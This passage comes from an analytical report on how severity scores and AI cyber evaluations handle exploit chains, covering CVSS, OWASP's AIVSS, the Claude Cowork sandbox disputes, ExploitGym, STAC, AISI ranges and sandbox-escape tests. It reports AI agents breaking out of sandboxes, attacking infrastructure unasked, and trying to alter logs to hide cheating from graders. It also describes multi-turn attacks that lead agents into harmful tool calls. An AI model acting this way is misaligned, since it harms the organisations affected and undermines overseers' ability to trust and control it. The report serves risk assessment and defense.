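The new ratings still don't cover everything an agent might reach. In one of FIRST's examples, an application gives users restricted access to shared resources, and a flaw lets an attacker open more of them. FIRST counts no harm to a subsequent system, because a permitted path already crossed the boundary. Agents work largely through permitted paths, such as the one from OpenAI's agents to the package store.

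### What the score leaves out for an agent

One of the store's flaws shows how permissions already granted can undermine a severity score. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, reports a score of 5.3 for the flaw, which let a logged-in user write data outside the intended folder under certain conditions. Needing a login normally makes a flaw less serious, but OpenAI's agents already had one. CVSS lets a company adjust the score when its own systems already meet such a condition, but somebody has to know which permissions its agents have.

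Credentials that an attacker could reach through a flaw are harder to include in the score. Two machines with the same flaw get the same base score, even if one stores a key that opens several clusters. A company can rate how much each machine's confidentiality matters. The formula assumes the highest importance by default, so this rating can lower the score of an unimportant machine but cannot raise the score of the one with the key.

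CVSS also doesn't measure how likely a model is to try the next step in a chain. Its threat metrics record whether attackers have exploited a flaw or published a way to exploit it, not whether a particular agent would. In zenniskayy's test of Theia, only one of three models wrote outside the project, though the flaw and its score were the same for all three.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has tried to fill some of these gaps with AIVSS, a scoring system for agentic AI, now in version 0.8. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and adds part of the distance between B and 10:

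uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. M is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

| Factor | When the agent scores 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts on critical systems without human approval |
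| Tools | It has broad and powerful tools |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its plans and tool use |
| Context | It decides using wide-ranging information about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely and has weak limits |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It keeps memories between sessions |
| Identity | It can take on other roles or cross between customers' systems |
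| Multi-agent | It works within a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or write and run code |

"Persistence" here means the agent's memory, not an intruder's lasting access.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them without further checks. The base score is 8.7 and the factors add up to 8. With T at 0.97, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 1.01, so the final score is 9.7 if there are no effective defences. In another example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1, but factors totalling 6.5 raise it to 7.1. OWASP advises that when most of the score comes from the uplift, restricting the agent will help more than patching the flaw.

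That advice suits permission lapses well, but the arithmetic is less convincing. All ten factors have equal weight, even though a chain may depend on just one. If the agent in the credentials example lost all its tools and the assessor changed nothing else, its score would fall only from 9.7 to 9.6. A careful assessor would also lower the base score, since an agent without tools can do little with the credentials.

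Half a point can also move a result into another severity band. OWASP gives the assistant with the changing goal a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. Under the scoring guide, an agent gets a full point only if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. It gets half a point if it can change only its own instructions or settings. With half a point, the assistant would score 6.7 (Medium) instead of 7.1 (High).

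AIVSS also separates serious cases poorly. CVSS spreads OWASP's ten examples across all four severity bands, with three rated Critical. AIVSS rates seven Critical and the other three High. OWASP says users should treat scores within a band as equal, so they couldn't use the scores to rank the seven Critical examples against each other. OWASP also cautions against averaging scores, because the steps between them are not equal.

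Defences can lower a score by only about a third, because M never falls below 0.67. This minimum is provisional, and OWASP justifies it by citing the unpredictability of agents. Strong defences would cut the credentials example from 9.7 to 6.5, but removing the credentials would close that route.

AIVSS requires a CVSS 4.0 score but not a published CVE number, although Spektion, a security vendor, objects that it depends on both. OWASP's examples are scenarios without CVE numbers, so an assessor can score a misconfiguration too. A bigger limitation for chains is that the formula accepts only one base score. OWASP cites agents' ability to chain flaws as a reason for AIVSS, but to score a chain, an assessor must first combine the flaws by FIRST's method.

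Some factors reflect permissions and credentials. OWASP also tells assessors to include every system an agent can reach when they rate harm to subsequent systems, so the same access may count both in the base score and under "tools" or "identity". None of the factors measures how readily an agent will try the next step in a chain, so a cautious model and a reckless one could score the same in the same product. Autonomy covers what an agent may do without approval, and non-determinism covers how much its behaviour varies.

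### A record of use

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue uses a simpler test than severity scores do. CISA (2025) describes it as a "living list" of CVEs and adds a flaw when there is evidence of active exploitation. In late August 2026, CISA added the Linux kernel flaw and the store flaw that OpenAI's agents had used.

Paganini reports that CISA added these two to its catalogue together with a flaw in ownCloud, a file-sharing program. Their scores were 7.8, 5.3 and 9.8, so CISA clearly doesn't select entries by severity. The listing shows that somebody has exploited the store flaw, which a company that ignores Medium flaws would otherwise miss. It doesn't mean the store flaw is as harmful as the ownCloud one.

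Listed flaws also differ in urgency. CISA gave federal agencies until 30 August to deal with the kernel and ownCloud flaws, but until 10 September for the store flaw. Under CISA's 10 June directive (CISA, 2026), agencies must repair high-risk flaws quickly and may defer others. The trade site ExecutiveGov lists four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of flaws found and the time available to repair them.

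These criteria reflect risk better than a base score does, but they still apply to one flaw at a time. The catalogue also lists flaws only after they have been exploited, and CISA added the kernel flaw more than five weeks after OpenAI's agents had used it. Because the catalogue contains only CVEs, it leaves out misconfigurations such as OpenAI's shared credential and Hugging Face's connector.

### The Claude Cowork dispute

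Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, lets office workers hand tasks to an agent. When Cowork runs on the user's own computer, the agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate it from everything else. On 1 July 2026 the security firm Armadin described two weaknesses in the Windows version. One gave an attacker full administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and the other removed the limits on which internet addresses the machine could contact.

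Armadin reported the chain on 20 March. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic replied four days later that the chain was not a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host computer.

Anthropic had a good argument, because an intruder who can run code as the user can normally already open that user's files and contact the internet. Armadin's chain led from the host into the virtual machine, so "full sandbox escape" is misleading if it suggests that a confined agent got out to the host. Armadin did show that an intruder could gain by working unnoticed inside the virtual machine, since security software has trouble monitoring activity there. CVSS has no base metric for concealment, so an analyst who accepted Armadin's concern would find it hard to reflect in a score.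 Armadin sells simulated attacks, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

Three weeks later, another team published a chain that ran in the opposite direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI sent Cowork one short message on a Mac. The agent used a known kernel flaw to become administrator inside the virtual machine, then read and changed files across the Mac, outside the folder the researchers had shared. The files it could reach included credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users had been exposed.

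Anthropic closed this report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, though later versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default. Techzine reports that the kernel flaw scored 7.8 and that a patch came out in mid-June, about five weeks before Accomplish AI published.

The objection to Armadin's chain doesn't apply here because, although the attack needed code running inside the virtual machine, Cowork exists to run an agent's code there. Anthropic had also set itself a stricter standard in May, when it described its sandboxes as "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach", whether the cause was a user, an attacker or a model finding a "creative" path (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *How we contain Claude across products*). By that standard, an agent that reaches credentials elsewhere on the Mac has crossed the boundary.

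The published demonstration started with a user message that the researchers wrote themselves, and a Mac's owner can already open the files on it. An outsider would gain something only if hostile text could get the agent to do the same, which the demonstration did not show. That uncertainty is a reason to lower the estimated chance of an attack, but not the estimated harm if one succeeds.

### When a prerequisite should lower a score

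The two Cowork chains suggest a way to judge prerequisites. S is the access an attacker or agent starts with, P is the access a flaw requires, and G is the access it gives. R(X) is everything reachable from access X without using that flaw, including through other flaws.

- If P is not in R(S), the prerequisite is a real obstacle and should lower the score.
- If P is in R(S), something else supplies it, and it should not lower the score for that system.
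- If G is already in R(P), the flaw gives no new access, and the analyst can reasonably rate it close to zero.

| Step | What it requires | What could supply it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armadin's chain | Code running on the host | Nothing Cowork is meant to provide, though another program's flaw might | Concealment, but little new access |
| The kernel flaw in Cowork | Code running in the virtual machine | Cowork's normal operation | Administrator rights there |
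| Cowork's access to the Mac | Administrator rights in the virtual machine | The kernel flaw | The user's files on the Mac |
| The kernel flaw at OpenAI | Code running on the package store | Earlier flaws in the store | Root on the store's machine and a way out of its container |

A weakness that requires physical access usually deserves a lower severity score, because few attackers can get to a particular machine and an agent running elsewhere cannot. Requiring an ordinary account is a weaker reason to lower the score on any system where agents have accounts. Requiring the ability to run code on the machine gives almost no protection from an agent with a command line there, since its operator has already granted that ability.

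Requiring administrator rights is also becoming less of an obstacle. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and built a working attack for each, at about $1,280 per flaw. Each attack turned ordinary access into root. That average comes from a large search, so an attacker targeting one well-maintained machine might pay more. Even so, a vendor that dismisses a weakness because only an administrator could use it is relying on the kernel to stop ordinary programs from gaining administrator rights.

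Whether another flaw supplies what an attack needs often depends on what else the customer runs. Anthropic could reasonably reject Armadin's report when it assessed Cowork alone. But on a computer that also has a coding assistant with one of the flaws Pillar found, the assistant could provide the code on the host that Armadin's chain needs. The intruder would already have the user's access, so the chain would mainly make them harder to detect. FIRST's format lets the vendor publish a score for the product alone and the customer add a score for the chain, naming the other flaw it depends on.

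## How evaluations of AI agents measure chains

A flaw's severity score doesn't show whether a particular agent would find the flaw, use it and carry on to the next step. Researchers study this by giving agents tasks in controlled settings, but most of their tests cover only part of a chain.

| Kind of test | What the agent starts with | What testers count |
|---|---|---|
| Single task | One program with a known flaw | Working attacks on that program |
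| Sequence of tool calls | A conversation in which the earlier steps seem to have happened already | Final, harmful calls |
| Network range | Access to a simulated company network | Steps completed and full takeovers |
| Test of inclination | A routine task in a weak sandbox | How often the agent goes outside |

### One flaw at a time

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, consists of single tasks built from 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. The agent has to use the flaw to execute code, and proves this by retrieving a hidden flag.

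Even one of these tasks can contain a small escalation chain. In the paper's case study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 began with a fault that caused a crash only in a test version of the browser engine. The agent made the same fault reveal a little memory in the released version, extended this to reading memory at will, and then ran code. It succeeded only when the testers had switched off several standard defences.

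To pass, the agent being tested must retrieve the flag using the flaw it was given. It gets one attempt of up to two hours, with no credit for partial progress. A second agent reads the record of the run to check that the first one used that flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%).

The two models retrieved 226 and 210 flags in total. In 69 and 90 of those cases, they broke in through a different flaw, often a more useful one near the flaw they were studying. Wang and colleagues reasonably excluded these cases so that they could compare models on the same flaws. But an attacker building a chain can use any flaw that works. Counting every flag raises the two rates to 25% and 23% and removes most of the gap between the models.

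The rules also exclude many of the primitives that mattered at OpenAI and Hugging Face. An agent that reads a credential or writes a file outside its folder scores nothing unless it then runs code, so the dataset upload that first exposed Hugging Face's production credentials would have counted as a failure.

Scores depend on persistence as well as skill. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The records show that Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding a flaw was unusable. When Wang's team extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, so its score under the normal limit understates what it can do.

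Newer models score much higher. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model of that name scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of that difference may come from solutions the model saw during training.

### Tool calls that look harmless separately

An agent can also do harm without using any software flaw. In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and later to clear out all compressed files. Each request is reasonable, but together they destroy the document.

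The team generated 483 such chains, each with two to six tool calls. One model planned the calls, another ran them in a simulated environment to check that they worked, and a third wrote the requests. Only the last call in a chain was harmful. On average, the eight models tested made that harmful call in 91.2% of cases.

That figure measures how readily a model finishes a chain that it seems to have started, not how many chains it would complete from the beginning. Li and colleagues wrote the earlier steps into the conversation as if the agent had already taken them, and an attacking model then had up to three turns to get the agent to take the last one.

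A forged history is a realistic threat if an attacker has taken over an account, or if an agent's software accepts old message logs. But the attacker in these tests was always the user, so the tests don't cover prompt injection.

The forged history also accounts for only part of the headline result. On 390 of the cases, attacks with the history succeeded 95.1% of the time, while single requests for the same final goal without it succeeded 72.8% of the time. Most of the harmful calls might therefore not have needed a chain. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them, GPT-4.1, also planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked.

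Attacks succeeded much less often with real file and browser tools, when the attacker had to discover what the environment contained. On 32 tasks, attacks with a prepared chain succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for attacks the attacking model improvised.

Li's team also tried several defences. One was an instruction for GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call against the whole conversation. It cut the attacker's first-turn success rate from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn the rate was back up to 86.7%. Guidance distilled from earlier attacks did better, holding the third-turn rate to 78.1%. Neither defence is strong, which supports the case for enforcing rules about whole paths outside the model, as SEAgent does.

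### Simulated company networks

AISI tests longer chains on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The three complete runs covered 32 steps each, so the other seven averaged about 18.

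On a chain this long, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly increases the share of runs an agent finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a 96% success rate per step to finish 30% of its runs. At 98% it would finish 52%, and at 99% it would finish 72%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. These samples are small, so three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

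The token budget also affects the result. AISI allows 100 million tokens for a range, compared with 2.5 million for each of the single tasks it uses to track progress. It found that models were still improving as they approached the 100 million limit, so a run that ends before the last step may only have run out of tokens.

Some runs stop for other reasons. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that this kind of result doesn't show why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

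The Last Ones has no defenders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find. The models therefore found paths that the designers had not mapped. Missing paths are also the main weakness of attack graphs drawn by hand.

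Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. These results suggest a true success rate of at least 74% under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the model, because a set-up error gave it a head start, no security team was watching and the testers had switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse.

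### What an agent does when nobody asks it to attack

Testers on a range tell the agent to break in. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster had no such instruction, so ability alone doesn't predict how often an agent will start a chain. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of how inclined Claude models are to escape. The test gives them routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside the sandbox that would help with the task.

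Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in between a fifth and a third of these cases. Misaligned behaviour after getting out, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani treat separately, was much rarer than in earlier models. Telling the model the sandbox's purpose and rules, checking its actions with auto mode and giving it a way to report a weakness all reduced the rate of reaching outside. The largest reduction from such measures was 96%, which would lower a rate of 25% to 1%.

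*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) says Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so it may escape more often in real use than in these tests. But Anthropic's weakened sandboxes are deliberately tempting, so a model may instead escape much less often in ordinary work.

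Tests of what an AI agent can do can accidentally reveal what it is inclined to do. AISI was measuring hacking skill in July when Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that it no longer is. Testing without internet access is safer, but it gives testers fewer chances to see how a model treats real people and organisations outside the test.

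The software around a model can change its inclination to attack as much as a new version of the model does. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure while they worked on ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software instead of the lighter, generic instructions that OpenAI gives its research models. In preliminary experiments, the production version of Codex also reduced the rate more than 100-fold.

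This is good evidence that a result from a bare research set-up can greatly overstate the risk to customers. It also means that a reassuring result from a product doesn't apply to the same model inside the laboratory. OpenAI reports only the ratio, but the underlying rates matter when many agents are running. If, hypothetically, the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one agent attacking in 1,000 independent runs would fall only from near certainty to 63%.

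### How retries change the odds

Small changes in assumptions can greatly change an agent's calculated chance of finishing a chain. Suppose a chain has ten steps and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each one on a single try. If it gets one try per step, its chance of finishing is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it gets ten independent tries per step and keeps its progress, its chance of passing each step is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, and its chance of finishing is about 99%.

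| Conditions | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| One try at each step | 0.1% |
| Ten tries at the whole chain, starting again after each failure | 1% |
| Ten independent tries at each step, keeping all progress | 99% |
| The same, but each failed try has a 10% chance of ending the attack through detection | 38% |
| Ten tries at each step, but any given step either always works or never does | 0.1% |
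| One try at each step, with two independent ways past it | 6% |

The second row also describes ten agents that work separately, with one try each. The third row describes ten agents that share every success, and the message boards at OpenAI made that sharing easier.

In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. Li and colleagues gave their attacker up to three turns, and it succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first. Three independent turns at that rate would have succeeded in 99.2% of cases, but the measured total was 91.2%. The cases left after each turn were harder, so about 45% of those that resisted the first turn gave way on the second, and only 21% of the remainder gave way on the third.

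OpenAI's models never solved 198 of ExploitGym's tasks across many attempts, and retries can't help if a task has no solution. Trying a different model may help more than repeating the same one. Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym tasks within two hours, while all the models together, including the six-hour runs, solved 239.

One attempt can also make the next one easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. If testers don't restore a range between runs, later successes partly result from earlier agents' work. Similarly, if a defender doesn't fully clean up after a real attack, the next attacker can build on what the previous one did.

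Price limits how many times an attacker can try. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs help an attacker if the cheaper model fails at random, but they help little if it always stalls at the same step.

Most ranges leave out detection, which helps the defender. In the table, a 10% chance of detection after each failure cuts the attacker's chance of success from 99% to 38%, with no change in the attacker's skill. RAND and AISI both want tests with active defenders for this reason. Alerts also have to reach someone who acts on them in time, which was the difficulty at Hugging Face.

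### What each way of scoring reveals and hides

Testers can score the same run in several ways. In a hypothetical chain of four steps, an agent's chances of completing each step, if it has completed the earlier ones, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.9. A human expert would need 40 hours for the third step and one hour for each of the others.

| Score | Result in this example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
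| End-to-end success | 3.6% of runs | Where the other runs failed |
| Furthest step reached | 1.8 steps on average | That one step is almost the whole obstacle |
| Success from a given starting step | 5% for the third step | Whether the agent could have arrived there by itself, without raising an alarm |
| Cost of the hardest step | 40 of the 43 hours | Whether the agent can link the steps together |

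An end-to-end evaluation measures the outcome that matters most, but it gives little warning. In this example, a tester who made 20 runs would have a 48% chance of seeing no full success. If the next model raised the probability of completing the third step from 0.05 to 0.5, the full success rate would rise tenfold to 36%, while the average number of steps completed would rise only from 1.8 to 2.5. The tester could not have predicted from either measure that improving one step would have this effect.

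Evaluators also need to check how an agent earned its end-to-end score. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide from an automatic grader that they had cheated to get an ExploitGym flag. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Starting from a chosen step is the most direct way to find the obstacle. To test the third step, for example, the tester sets up the network as it would look after the first two had succeeded, then runs the third many times. Each step's success rate then assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the rates gives the chance of completing the whole chain. The set-up is the weak point, because an agent that has reached the third step itself has notes and tools that a fresh one lacks, and it may have set off alarms on the way. *STAC* is an extreme case, since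 Li's team prepared everything except the last step.

A tester can also measure how much effort each step takes an attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) criticise existing evaluations as ad hoc and propose examining every phase of an attack, which helps to show where AI would remove the obstacle that takes the most effort. In the example, an agent that did all three easy steps would save the expert only 7% of the time, while one that halved the work on the hard third step would save 47%. This score therefore suits cases where a person uses AI for help. It is less suited to agents that act alone, because they may lose track of the plan even at a step that takes an expert little effort.

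Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Anthropic's testing partner, sets out a way to rate the difficulty of a whole scenario before anyone tests a model on it. Assessors score each step, s, for the human skill it requires in areas such as reconnaissance, finding flaws and avoiding detection. They give one further score, P, for planning across the whole operation. The total for n steps is

P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

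The exponentials give the hardest step the most weight, and the total can never be lower than that step's score. Leaving planning aside, a step rated 3.0 followed by nine steps rated 1.0 comes to 3.6, while ten steps rated 3.0 come to 5.3. The length of the chain therefore affects the total, whereas a combined CVSS score does not reflect it. In Irregular's example, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, the hardest of ten steps scores 3.4 and the whole operation scores 5.4.

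Irregular recommends publishing the score for each step along with the total, because very different operations can have the same total. Irregular chose the weights by judgement, including the two-point limit on what planning can add. The scale also measures difficulty for people, and a step that is tedious for an expert may be trivial for an agent that doesn't tire.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, builds probabilistic risk models to estimate expected harm, which none of these scores gives. The models divide an attack into steps and combine estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. A range leaves out some of these factors, such as the number of attackers. The models' results depend on experts translating a test score into a chance of success against a real company, and there is little data to check their estimates.

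### The case for isolated tasks

The best argument for isolated tasks is that they measure success rates more precisely. With 898 tasks, the margin of error on Mythos Preview's 17% is about 2.5 percentage points either way, if the tasks are independent. With ten runs on a range, the margin is ten times as wide. AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons from its larger set of single tasks.

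Isolated tasks also make it easier to find causes. Wang and colleagues could switch individual defences on and off for the same flaw. When they repeated the tasks each model had solved, this time with standard defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. On a range, an agent that met a stronger defence might take another route, and the tester would learn less about the defence.

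Isolated tasks are cheap to build and score but can be expensive to run. Running GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the full set. Ten range runs at $85 each would cost $850. Most of the expense of a range comes from designing a realistic network and, in tests with defenders, from staffing it.

Critics reply that a model can be good at single tasks without being able to carry out a whole operation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching plan or recover from their own mistakes. Its scenarios use attack trees, which are related to attack graphs, to record what each step depends on. Irregular concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk, but its own finding suggests the opposite, because a model that passes the tasks but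 can't combine them is less dangerous than its scores imply.

The underestimate appears as models improve, because single tasks stop separating the best models once all of them do well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and using flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The difference was much larger on Zero Energy than those scores would lead a reader to expect, with Astra succeeding in every completed run and Sol in none. Different organisations ran these tests, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the way small differences in success at each step multiply over a long chain.

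Results from isolated tests still help explain such a jump. Irregular found that Astra was about as good as Sol at evading detection (52% and 51%). This suggests that Astra's advantage on a range without defenders might shrink on a range with them, which nobody could infer from the number of completed runs. AISI uses both kinds of test, and a sensible order is to find the step where an agent stalls on a range and then study that step in isolation.

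### Do the companies' thresholds cover whole operations?

AI companies use such results to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has levels called High and Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model reaches Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of "end-to-end" attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

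A model doesn't have to meet both tests to reach the Critical level, and only the second is about whole operations. OpenAI at first said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra became the company's first model to reach it. Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if Astra qualified through its skill at finding flaws, though the testers might also have meant different things by "hardened".

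Anthropic seems to have no formal cyber threshold like OpenAI's, though its position is harder to establish. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and replaced separate capability thresholds for each field with a safety roadmap. That description seems too broad, because Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 puts cyber evaluations under a separate heading from those the policy requires. Anthropic does restrict Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and block some cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1.

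The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined its cyber level by whether a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. The definition refers to whole attacks, but a model could meet it by making one expensive step cheap for human attackers. This is close to the approach of Rodriguez and colleagues.

These thresholds measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to carry out an attack, and are little help in predicting whether it would start one unasked. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and not Critical, and Sol agents still took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic covers that possibility in its assessment of alignment risk, which it raised from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its own and others' cybersecurity tests. A company that relies on the cyber rating alone would miss chains in which a moderately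 capable agent can't finish its task and has access to a credential it shouldn't have.
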